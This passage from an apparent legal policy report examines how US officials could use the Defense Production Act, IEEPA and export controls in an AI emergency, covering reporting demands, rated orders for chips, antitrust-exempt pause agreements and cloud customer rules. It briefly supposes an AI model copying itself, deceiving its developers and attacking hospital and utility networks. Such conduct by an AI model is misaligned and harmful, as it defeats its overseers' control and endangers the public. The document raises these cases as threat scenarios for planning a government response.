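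The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705. Commerce could send developers the same questions now without a new executive order, because the older delegation remains in force. It would need to reconsider the thresholds, since developers have exceeded 10^26 operations in ordinary commercial work.

### The legal objections

Republicans in Congress, industry lobbyists and free-market groups attacked the demands as a misuse of the Act. No company sued, so no court ruled on their arguments.

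Critics complained that the Biden administration was using the Act to restrain an industry, when its purpose is to increase production. That is largely the purpose of Titles I and III, but a duty to report restrains companies very little, and section 705 covers any information needed to administer the Act, including studies of what American industry can do. Questions about the size and location of computing clusters fit that purpose easily, since the answers measure industrial capacity. Questions about safety tests fit less well, and the government would have to argue that it cannot rely on AI for defense without knowing how the models fail and whether a rival could steal them.

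That argument is plausible, but it would have been easier to win before June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The words "in his discretion" still help the government because they expressly leave a judgment to the president. They do not help if a judge concludes that the demand's real purpose was to build a safety regime that Congress never enacted, since the information would then serve something other than the Act.

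Critics also said that AI was not an emergency. This is the weakest of the three objections, because section 705 does not require one. BIS surveys industries in peacetime, and the president does not have to declare anything first. Congress wrote emergency provisions into the Act where it wanted them. For example, some of the limits on Title III spending do not apply during a declared national emergency. H.R. 7688 would make an emergency a condition for Title I, which would be unnecessary if the whole Act already required one.

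The third objection was that nobody had used the power for continuous reporting. Commerce had previously used it for one-time surveys of an industry, and now it wanted a report every quarter with no end date. The government has a good answer in the statute, which authorizes the president to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records". Keeping records is by nature a continuing duty. But officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, and that is hard to reconcile with an open-ended program in which BIS writes new questions each quarter.

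Novelty also counts against the government under the major questions doctrine, but this rule only made a few very rich companies file quarterly reports, a much smaller burden than the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. The Institute for Law & AI's high rating of the Act is easier to defend for reporting than for anything more coercive.

A single demand sent in a crisis would avoid most of this legal risk because it would have a defined purpose and a fixed list of questions, much like the surveys BIS has run for decades. The risk lies in continuous monitoring, and a government that wanted that would do better to ask Congress to authorize it.

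### What a reporting demand cannot do

Section 705 lets officials demand information, but it does not let them forbid a training run, delay a release or order a company to fix problems it has found. A developer that reported alarming test results could lawfully release the model the next day, unless another law prohibited it.

A demand also does not produce knowledge that the company lacks. The 2023 order required developers to hand over test results, but a developer that had not tested for a dangerous ability had nothing to report. Officials might try to test the model themselves under the power to inspect "property". Model weights are arguably property, but running a model for days to see what it can do goes well beyond inspecting records, and no court has considered whether the power to inspect "property" covers it.

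The confidentiality rule can also hinder warnings, such as telling hospitals or power companies about a model's hacking abilities. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information it provides unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense.

The power to take sworn testimony may be the most useful part of Section 705 in a fast-moving crisis. It applies to "any person", so if a developer were losing control of a model, officials could question its alarmed employees directly, under oath and with a lawyer present, without relying on the company's account. Officials could learn within a day or two that a model was copying itself or deceiving its developers, but taking testimony would not stop the model.

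## Defense Production Act priority orders and computing power

Officials defending networks against a hostile AI model would need computers, and private companies own most of them. Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers to obtain computing power. The priorities power puts government orders ahead of others. The allocations power lets the president decide who receives materials, services or facilities, how much they get and on what conditions.

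A 2012 executive order split both powers among six departments. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) explains that the Energy Department holds them for energy, the health department for medical supplies, and Commerce for everything that no other department covers. That includes chips and cloud computing. Agencies use priorities routinely, mostly for military purchases. They have also used them after disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts between August 25 and November 30, 2017, after a series of hurricanes.

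### How a rated order works

The rules for Commerce's share are in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS administers them. An order goes through these steps:

1. An official confirms that the work counts as national defense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Priorities Assistance*, FEMA makes that finding in writing for homeland security, emergency response and critical infrastructure.
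2. The agency writes the order, which must carry a priority rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that it is a rated order. "Immediately" does not count as a date. If any of the four is missing, the order is an ordinary one.
3. The supplier accepts or rejects in writing. It has 15 working days for a DO rating, the lower of the two levels, and 10 for a DX rating. In an emergency the agency can cut this to six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if it is imminent.
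4. The supplier rearranges its work to meet the delivery date. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. A directive from Commerce can outrank all of them.
5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for parts and services, and its suppliers do the same. A company building a navigation system under a DO rating, for example, must use that rating to buy the semiconductors.

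A supplier has few grounds for refusing a priority order. It must reject a delivery date it can't meet, but must then offer the earliest date it can. It can't reject a date because of a prior commitment to an unrated customer. It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. Commerce can override these refusals. The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers.

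Willfully refusing a priority order is a crime, with the same penalties as refusing a demand for information. Section 707 of the Act bars damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later strikes the order down. But the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025) warns that a company that gives priority to a defective, and therefore unrated, order is exposed to its other customers' claims.

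A displaced customer is therefore unlikely to get compensation from the supplier, and not much more likely to get it from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost its steel contract because the government had requisitioned the mill's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing.

### The COVID-19 record

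President Trump invoked the Act for medical supplies on March 18, 2020. Nine days later he directed the health department to use it to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, and on April 8 the department announced a $489.4 million contract with the company for 30,000 of them. The first machines reached hospitals in the Chicago area on April 17, and GM completed the order at the end of August.

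| Step | Days after March 18, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Directive on General Motors | 9 |
| Mask export limits take effect | 20 |
| Ventilator contract | 21 |
| First GM ventilators reach hospitals | 30 |
| GM completes the 30,000 | about 166 |

These dates don't show that the rating made the ventilators arrive sooner. GM had announced its partnership with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, a week before the president's directive and was already preparing to build the machines. The rating may have helped it get parts ahead of other buyers, but nobody knows what GM would have done without it. By late summer, hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared in March.

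The record on N95 masks is just as mixed. On April 2 the president told officials to use the Act to get masks from 3M, and four days later the company agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mostly from its factory in China. A priority rating has no force in China, so the imports depended on 3M's cooperation and on the Chinese authorities. The Pentagon was also paying to expand American production. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it awarded $133 million for masks in April under Title III, the Act's subsidy power. The later growth in supply is therefore hard to attribute to the rated orders.

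Export limits were the fastest measure to bind a whole industry. On April 7, 2020, FEMA began barring exports of N95 masks and other protective equipment without its approval, under a temporary rule that it later extended until June 30, 2021. Days earlier, 3M had objected that stopping its shipments to Canada and Latin America would have serious humanitarian consequences and might provoke other countries to retaliate. The government let many of those shipments continue. FEMA did not publish its general rules for using Title I, the *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System*, until May 13, five weeks after the export limits took effect.

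Vaccine orders drew the loudest complaints about displaced customers. The government put priority ratings on equipment and chemicals for vaccine makers, and other manufacturers had to wait. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because the contractor that filled its vials had to make room for vaccine orders. Patients went without new supplies until the following spring. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials correctly replied that there was no export ban, but a supplier that must fill rated American orders first can have little left to export.

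### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose an AI system is breaking into hospital and utility networks, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wants to run defensive models that find and repair the flaws being exploited. CISA needs 10,000 AI chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $21.6 million at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. No agency is known to have used a priority order this way, but the regulations give a fairly clear timetable.

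| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0, 9 a.m. | CISA asks FEMA for a written finding that the work is national defense and confirms that it may use a DO rating. |
| Day 0, 2 p.m. | CISA sends a cloud provider a rated order for 10,000 chips in US data centers, starting at 8 a.m. on day 2, with a six-hour limit for an answer. |
| Day 0, 8 p.m. | The provider accepts. It has 3,000 idle chips and must take 7,000 from customers. |
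| Day 1 | The provider warns those customers, who save their work. |
| Day 2 | CISA gets the chips and loads its models. |
| Day 32 | The order ends and customers return. If CISA needs longer, it must send an amended order, and the provider gets a new chance to answer. |

The regulations don't rank unrated customers, so the provider chooses which of them lose their chips. It would probably start with customers who pay less for capacity it can withdraw at short notice, then turn to AI companies, which rent chips by the thousand. A developer in the middle of a training run can save its progress, but it loses a month. A hospital that uses the same chips to read scans has no automatic exemption. It would have to persuade the provider to spare it or ask officials for its own rating.

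The timetable could slip for several reasons. If the Pentagon already holds a DO order on some of those chips, CISA would need a DX rating or a Commerce directive to displace it. The provider might offer 10,000 chips scattered across many sites, which would work for scanning thousands of separate programs but not for training a large model, so the order has to specify how the chips are connected. Title I also provides no money, so the provider may refuse the order if CISA can't pay on the provider's usual terms.

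The own-use exception is a bigger problem. A developer that owns its data centers and has rented out no chips in the past two years can refuse the order altogether. If it has rented out 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, it has to supply only about 5,000. Priority orders might therefore not reach some of the largest clusters unless Commerce overrides the exception, which would risk a lawsuit. The rules do not cover data centers abroad.

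Title I, the legal basis for these orders, could also lapse, because a stopgap law extended it past September 30 only until December 11, 2026. If it does, an older law, the Selective Service Act, would still support priority ratings on orders for the armed forces. The Pentagon could probably use that law to protect its own networks, but it would be a weak basis for an order to defend hospitals.

### Forcing a developer to supply a model

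The chips would be of little use without a capable model, and a developer might refuse to supply one on the government's terms. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in such a dispute. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act could be used this way depends on what the government demands.

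Priority access to the developer's ordinary service is easy to justify because agencies regularly use priority ratings for software and IT services, and the developer would be selling the government what it sells everyone else.

A demand for the same model without the developer's use restrictions is a much closer legal question. The government would say that the model is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The developer would answer that its restrictions are part of the product and that it sells no unrestricted version. The priority rules favor the developer at first, because a supplier may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but Commerce can override that refusal. The allocations power is broader still, since it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he or she thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favors the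 government, and I would give it more weight in a real emergency than in a contract dispute.

A demand that the developer retrain its model to remove the safeguards is the hardest to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and suppliers may ordinarily refuse orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that FEMA and its parent department claim the power to compel new products but doubted that the Act's text supports that claim. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. However, a federal magistrate judge refused in 2016 to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though under a different and weaker statute. A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, but courts have not settled that question.

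In a crisis, officials might have good reason to want a model with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is less useful for defense. Developers already give CAISI, the government's testing center, versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That would weaken a developer's claim that no such product exists, although lending a model to testers under a voluntary agreement is different from selling it. A developer that objected would probably comply under protest to avoid the criminal penalty, while asking a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

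### Using allocation to starve a training run

On paper, the allocations power is the closest thing in the Act to a power to halt AI development. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce can issue a directive requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibiting the use of particular facilities. Read literally, that could cover a data center in the middle of a training run. The company must accept the directive and comply as far as it can.

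BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the current procedures. Commerce must first write a plan that describes the problem, the facilities affected, the start and end dates, and the likely effect on the civilian market. The plan requires no public comment or waiting period, so a determined staff could finish it in a few days. If the measure would control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also approve a finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense.

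The harder obstacle is that the allocation power is meant for shortages, and a dangerous training run is not one. Commerce may allocate only when priority orders can't meet a defense need, or when using them would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Officials might try to create a shortage by ordering every chip the developer is using, but an agency may not use a rated order to request more than it needs, and a judge would quickly see the pretext.

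The government's position is stronger if it actually needs the chips. In the CISA example, the provider decides which customers to displace, but Commerce could use a directive to make that choice itself and take the chips from the developer whose training run worried it most. Commerce would still have to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and the order would end when the defensive work did. The order could delay the run for a few weeks, which may be enough time to inspect a model, but it would not support a lasting ban.

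The Institute for Law & AI considers a more ambitious use of the Defense Production Act, in which the Commerce Department would allocate chips only to developers that meet licensing requirements, or order developers that do not to prioritize other work. It calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. It reports that no administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. FEMA's 2020 mask rule is a partial exception, since it allocated masks to domestic use, but it did not ration them among American buyers. With so little precedent, a developer would have a strong argument under the major questions doctrine that Congress never gave the Commerce Department control over AI research.

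H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the Act, would tighten the limits. Any control over the general civilian distribution of a material could last at most one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as applying to all of Title I. But the bill places it in the subsection on civilian distribution, so a court might conclude that ordinary rated orders don't need a declaration. Finally, the bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from the main grant of power, leaving only measures the president considers necessary.

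### Agreements to pause or slow down

Developers could also agree to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders were coming to think a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown legally risky.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause by AI companies could violate antitrust law. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, so safety may not be a defense even where a court does weigh benefits. The features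 that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies that lose such cases pay triple damages. Ordinary ways of getting advance reassurance from the antitrust agencies often take months, according to Just Security.

Felstead proposes clearer guidance from the agencies or a new statute as remedies. Section 708 of the Act offers another route. It gives companies a defense against claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use it to pause, or to agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs.

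Until 2009, section 708 covered agreements to help defense through preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity. Congress then replaced that wording with agreements "to help provide for the national defense", which gives a much stronger legal basis for an agreement to pause production.

The process has several stages:

- The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense.
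- The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
- The government announces each meeting to draft the agreement at least seven days in advance, sends antitrust officials to it and keeps a full transcript. It can close meetings on sensitive subjects.
- The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do. The agreement then lasts up to five years.

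The official also needs procedural rules already in place, which FEMA has. A well-prepared government might finish an agreement in a few weeks, but the pandemic agreement took much longer. President Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, and FEMA published a draft on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). FEMA completed the agreement on August 17, 143 days after the delegation (FEMA 2021). It announced the agreement's plan for protective equipment on December 8, after 256 days (FEMA 2020).

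Congress has allowed a faster process when an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". If the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary, the government can skip the ten-day consultation and publish its notices later. An AI attack on the power grid would qualify, but a model that only showed alarming behavior in a laboratory would not.

The defense applies only if a company proves that its conduct fell within the approved agreement and that the government actively supervised it. While the agreement is still in draft, the defense covers negotiating it but not an early joint pause. The Congressional Research Service thinks the defense probably doesn't cover state consumer protection claims, and it does not bind foreign competition authorities. The participants must also be reasonably representative of the industry, so a pact among three leading developers might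 not qualify.

Section 708 currently lets nuclear fuel companies work together to secure the supply for American reactors, under agreements the Justice Department has approved. Those companies had a commercial reason to take part because they were trying to expand. AI developers that joined a pause would give up revenue, and the Act would not stop any of them from withdrawing.

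## Emergency economic powers and the unfinished rule on cloud customers

The Defense Production Act mainly reaches companies in the United States. Presidents usually turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to act against people abroad or Americans who deal with them. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to narrow the peacetime use of the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. A sanctions order under IEEPA can bind every bank in the country within hours, but a January 2021 order that relied on it to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers has still not produced a binding rule.

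### How IEEPA works

1. The president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad.
2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat. If an existing emergency already covers it, the president can skip this step.
3. The president signs an executive order that says which people or transactions it covers and which department will enforce it. An annex can name the first targets.
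4. The department acts. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can add a foreign company to its sanctions list, after which anyone in the United States who holds the company's property must freeze it and stop dealing with the company. The Commerce Department more often restricts a type of transaction, such as buying telecoms equipment from a hostile country.
5. OFAC licenses exceptions, often to give customers time to wind up their contracts, and the president reports to Congress every six months.

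A government can complete the first four steps in a day, since IEEPA requires no hearing or public comment. OFAC gives its targets no warning, because they could then move their money. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Treasury froze the American assets of VTB, one of Russia's largest banks. It relied on an emergency that President Biden had declared ten months earlier.

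The civil penalty for a violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Sanctioned companies can sue or ask OFAC to remove them from the list, but judges usually defer to the government on national security.

### Foreign actors and domestic developers

IEEPA suits the stolen-weights scenario well. The Treasury could sanction the thieves, the companies that host the stolen model and anyone who buys access to it. Sanctions would make it harder for them to rent American chips or get paid in dollars, but would not recover the stolen copy.

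IEEPA fits a California developer that loses control of its model much less well, because the threat originates in the United States. The statute also covers only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Government lawyers could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, or argue that hostile states would exploit the model. OFAC reads "interest" broadly, and courts have often agreed. In December 2001, OFAC froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, for raising money for Hamas, and a federal appeals court upheld the freeze in 2003. But the charity's foreign connection was the reason for the freeze, whereas a foreign pension fund's small stake in an AI company has nothing to do with whether the company's model is dangerous.

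In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, which gives judges another reason to doubt broad readings of it. An order forbidding the developer to serve foreign customers would be easier to defend, but it would not restrict training or domestic release.

Presidents can also limit their own orders. In April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking from abroad and authorized sanctions against those responsible. President Biden revised the sanctions in January 2025 through the order *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2025 President Trump restricted them to foreign persons. He would now have to amend the order before using them against an American developer.

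### Informational materials and published weights

Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and artworks.

This exemption has already stopped one technology ban. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Fifty-two days later a federal judge blocked the order to remove it from app stores, finding that the ban probably regulated informational materials indirectly.

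No court has decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption. A developer would argue that published weights are like a dataset or a scientific paper, a file of numbers anyone can download and study. The government would answer that weights are more like a machine than a book because people obtain them to run them. OFAC's regulations give each side some support. They protect works that already exist, which describes published weights, but deny the exemption to software under export controls. Those controls generally exclude software its maker has published for anyone to download.

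The developer probably has the better argument when the weights are already on the open internet. If a Chinese company released a dangerous open-weight model, a president could use IEEPA to stop Americans from paying the company or hosting its servers, but a ban on downloading the model would be vulnerable in court. A thief selling secret weights, by contrast, would struggle to present the sale as the free exchange of ideas that Congress wanted to protect.

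### The order on cloud customers

Hackers often rent American servers for an attack and abandon them before investigators reach them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may keep no record of their customers' identities. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address this problem. The order "closes" a critical loophole, according to *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021).

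Trump's executive order *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021) relied on the national emergency Obama declared in 2015, so Trump did not need to declare a new one. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations within 180 days that would require American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power and storage, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It placed no immediate requirements on the providers.

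Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, an optional step in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule, and received 21 comments. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 gave Commerce a new 90-day deadline and a second task, making cloud providers report foreigners who train large AI models on their machines. BIS published a proposal covering both tasks 91 days after the order.

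| Step | Date | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump signs Executive Order 13984 | January 19, 2021 | 0 |
| Deadline for a proposed rule | July 18, 2021 | 180 |
| Commerce publishes an advance notice | September 24, 2021 | 248 |
| President Biden adds AI training reports | October 30, 2023 | 1,014 |
| BIS publishes the proposed rule | January 29, 2024 | 1,105 |
| Comments close | April 29, 2024 | 1,196 |
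| President Trump revokes Biden's AI order | January 20, 2025 | 1,462 |
| Still no final rule | December 5, 2026 | 2,146 |

### What the rule would have required

The proposal, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had three main parts.

The first was a customer identification program, similar to banks' know-your-customer checks. Before opening an account for a foreigner, a provider would have to obtain a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the identity of the customer and of anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. It would also have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers would have to run the same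 checks, and a provider would have to drop a reseller that failed to fix its problems.

The second part, on AI, would give a provider 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreigner training a large model with potential for malicious hacking, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The report would identify the customer and give the expected amount of computation, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security around the weights. The duty would also cover indirect deals, such as an American cloud company investing in a foreign startup by giving it computing credits. BIS left the technical threshold for a reportable model to a later notice.

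Third, the proposal would have let Commerce order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a country that was a major source of abuse. Under the first part, providers might also have turned away customers whose identity they could not verify, but only this part would have let Commerce choose whom to shut out. Commerce could not have used this power quickly, because Executive Order 13984 forbids such measures until 180 days after the final identification rules. The proposal was also inconsistent about when a measure would then take effect. Its introduction said 30 days after publication, while the regulation itself gave providers at least 180 days.

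### The objections and the replies

Most of the argument on record consists of industry comments objecting to the 2024 proposal. BIS would normally have answered them in a final rule, but it has not issued one, so its only published replies are to the comments from 2021.

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services, so it counted every telecoms reseller in the country for its upper estimate.

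The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and similar companies, thought even the upper estimate was far too low. It argued that the definition of a cloud product was so loose that it might cover blogging platforms. BIS had allowed 20 minutes to check each customer, while banks in a 2022 survey reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

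The bank comparison is weak, because banks must look for money laundering as well as confirm who a customer is. The coalition's argument about volume is stronger. BIS assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 affected accounts a year. A large web host might open 100,000, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take about 16 full-time employees.

BIS had tried to reduce the burden. Providers could design checks to suit their own risks, and resellers could adopt their supplier's program. A company with good defenses against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though the exemption did not cover the AI reports.

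The privacy objection was that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. BIS replied that providers would collect basic details from everyone but verify only foreigners. However, the draft also required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, so Americans would have faced some checking too. The coalition also worried that people under repressive governments who rely on private networks would have to identify themselves to use them. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and other groups warned in a joint letter that the checks could erode trust abroad in American providers. BIS dropped the 2021 order's requirement to record national identification numbers, and said European privacy law either did not protect the other data or allowed its collection.

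The most damaging objection was that the checks might not work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in September 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, because hackers could use stolen identities or move to providers overseas. BIS conceded that it lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

That criticism applies less to AI training. A hacker can rent one server with a stolen credit card, but someone training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks and pays millions of dollars, so a provider has more reason and more opportunity to find out who the customer is. SIIA asked Commerce to consider the AI reports in a separate rule so that they would get more thorough attention. A separate rule might also have been quicker, since it would have affected only the few companies with enough chips, not web hosts.

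The coalition also argued that IEEPA does not cover dealings between an American provider and an American customer, and that raising the cost of services that carry information abroad indirectly regulates informational materials. The government could answer that providers must ask every customer a few questions to identify the foreign ones. It would have had more trouble defending the plan to set the AI threshold in a later notice without public comment, because the threshold would determine who had to report.

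### Why the rule stalled

The government has not published a reason for the delay, but timing probably explains part of it. President Trump signed the order a day before leaving office, and the Biden administration took three years to propose a rule. After comments closed, it had 266 days left to answer them and did not finish the rule. When Trump returned, he revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction to require training reports, but the revocation did not cover his own 2021 order.

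AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal appears to have followed. The rule is best described as formally pending but dormant, 950 days after comments closed. BIS could still revive it, but a careful agency would probably ask for new comments, because the existing ones are old and the order behind half the proposal is no longer in force. BIS also expected to give companies up to a year to comply with a final rule.

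Officials have also tried to control cloud access through export law. In May 2025 BIS said it would rescind Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip exports. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that this would leave no American export control on renting out computing power. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips through an interim final rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, among others, but it does not create a general duty to identify cloud customers.

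### Blocking a customer and finding one

Trump told Commerce to propose a rule for public comment, but IEEPA did not require this. OFAC regularly issues sanctions regulations without advance comment, under the foreign affairs exemption, and Trump could have told Commerce to do the same. Even an immediate rule would have taken months to have much effect, because many providers would first have had to build a system for verifying identities. Banks, by contrast, can check a new sanctions list against customer records they already keep.

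The difference would matter if a foreign group were running a stolen model on rented American chips. The Treasury could sanction the group that day, and any cloud provider that knew the group was a customer would have to cut it off. But if the group had rented through a reseller in another country, the provider might see only the reseller's name. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the provider could be breaking the law without knowing it, and the risk of a fine would not help it identify which account to close.

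Officials would have one faster way to find out which foreign customers are renting large numbers of chips. IEEPA lets the government require anyone to keep records and report on transactions covered by the law, and Executive Order 13984 lets Commerce use all IEEPA powers needed to carry out the order's purposes. BIS found in 2024 that four large providers dominated the market. Commerce could require those four, and up to five specialist AI cloud companies, to name the foreign customers and resellers renting large numbers of chips. Limiting the demand to nine or fewer companies would avoid the clearance process for government questionnaires.

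Such a demand could go out within a day or two, but the answers would be only as good as the companies' records. Commerce could not close accounts itself until the president amended the 2021 order, because the order's 180-day waiting period starts only once there is a final rule. Until then, it would have to pass the names to the Treasury.

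## Export-control letters and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block an American company's export the same day it decides to, but it cannot yet order cloud companies to close a foreign customer's account. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date and does not require a declared emergency. The Act lets BIS regulate goods, software and technical data that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's two quickest tools are a private letter to one company and the Entity List, a public list of foreign buyers.

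### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls apply to products on a published list. Part 744 of the export regulations adds controls that depend on the buyer or the use. An exporter that knows its product will help someone make biological weapons, for example, needs a license even if the product normally doesn't require one.

BIS does not have to wait until the exporter knows. Many of the provisions in part 744 also let the agency inform a company that a particular export needs a license, which is how the "is-informed" letter got its name. The paragraph that covers advanced chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, works as follows:

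1. BIS decides that an export carries an "unacceptable risk" of ending up in a restricted use, such as a Chinese supercomputer.
2. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, a Commerce Department official, gives the notice or directs someone else to give it. Neither the president nor any other department has to sign.
3. BIS notifies the company. A phone call is enough, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days.
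4. The company stops the exports and may apply for licenses. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), it must also halt shipments already on their way.

Each letter describes the items or activities covered and how BIS will review license applications, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). In milder letters, BIS asks a company to check a customer more carefully or to voluntarily stop selling to it.

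An is-informed letter binds its recipient immediately because the regulations already forbid exporting without a required license, and the letter imposes a license requirement on that company. The penalties match those under IEEPA, except that the basic civil fine, before adjustment for inflation, is $300,000 rather than $250,000. Punishment can take years. In September 2020, according to the research firm Kharon, BIS told Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, that it needed a license to sell certain items to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In February 2026, the company agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges over unlicensed shipments to SMIC.

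A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not publish its letters, so a rival selling the same product may not know that one exists. The public usually learns of a letter because publicly traded companies must tell investors about events that could seriously affect their earnings. Even then, press reports and company statements can conflict. In May 2025, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*, the chief executive of the software company Synopsys denied having received a letter on the day the press reported that BIS had sent one. Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecast. A privately held AI developer would normally have no duty to disclose a letter.

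### Letters about chips and design software

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license, "effective immediately", to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 AI chips to China and Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quotes the company's filing, which appeared five days later. According to Fortune (2022), AMD reported similar restrictions, and Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. By September 1, BIS had adjusted the terms to let Nvidia continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100.

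On October 7, 42 days after Nvidia's letter, BIS announced a general rule for all exporters of such chips, and it published the rule on October 13 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The letter had stopped the two main sellers while officials finished the rule.

Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China, including the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion in H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

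The policy changed within months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses, and in August the government issued the first ones, expecting 15 percent of the revenue in return. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

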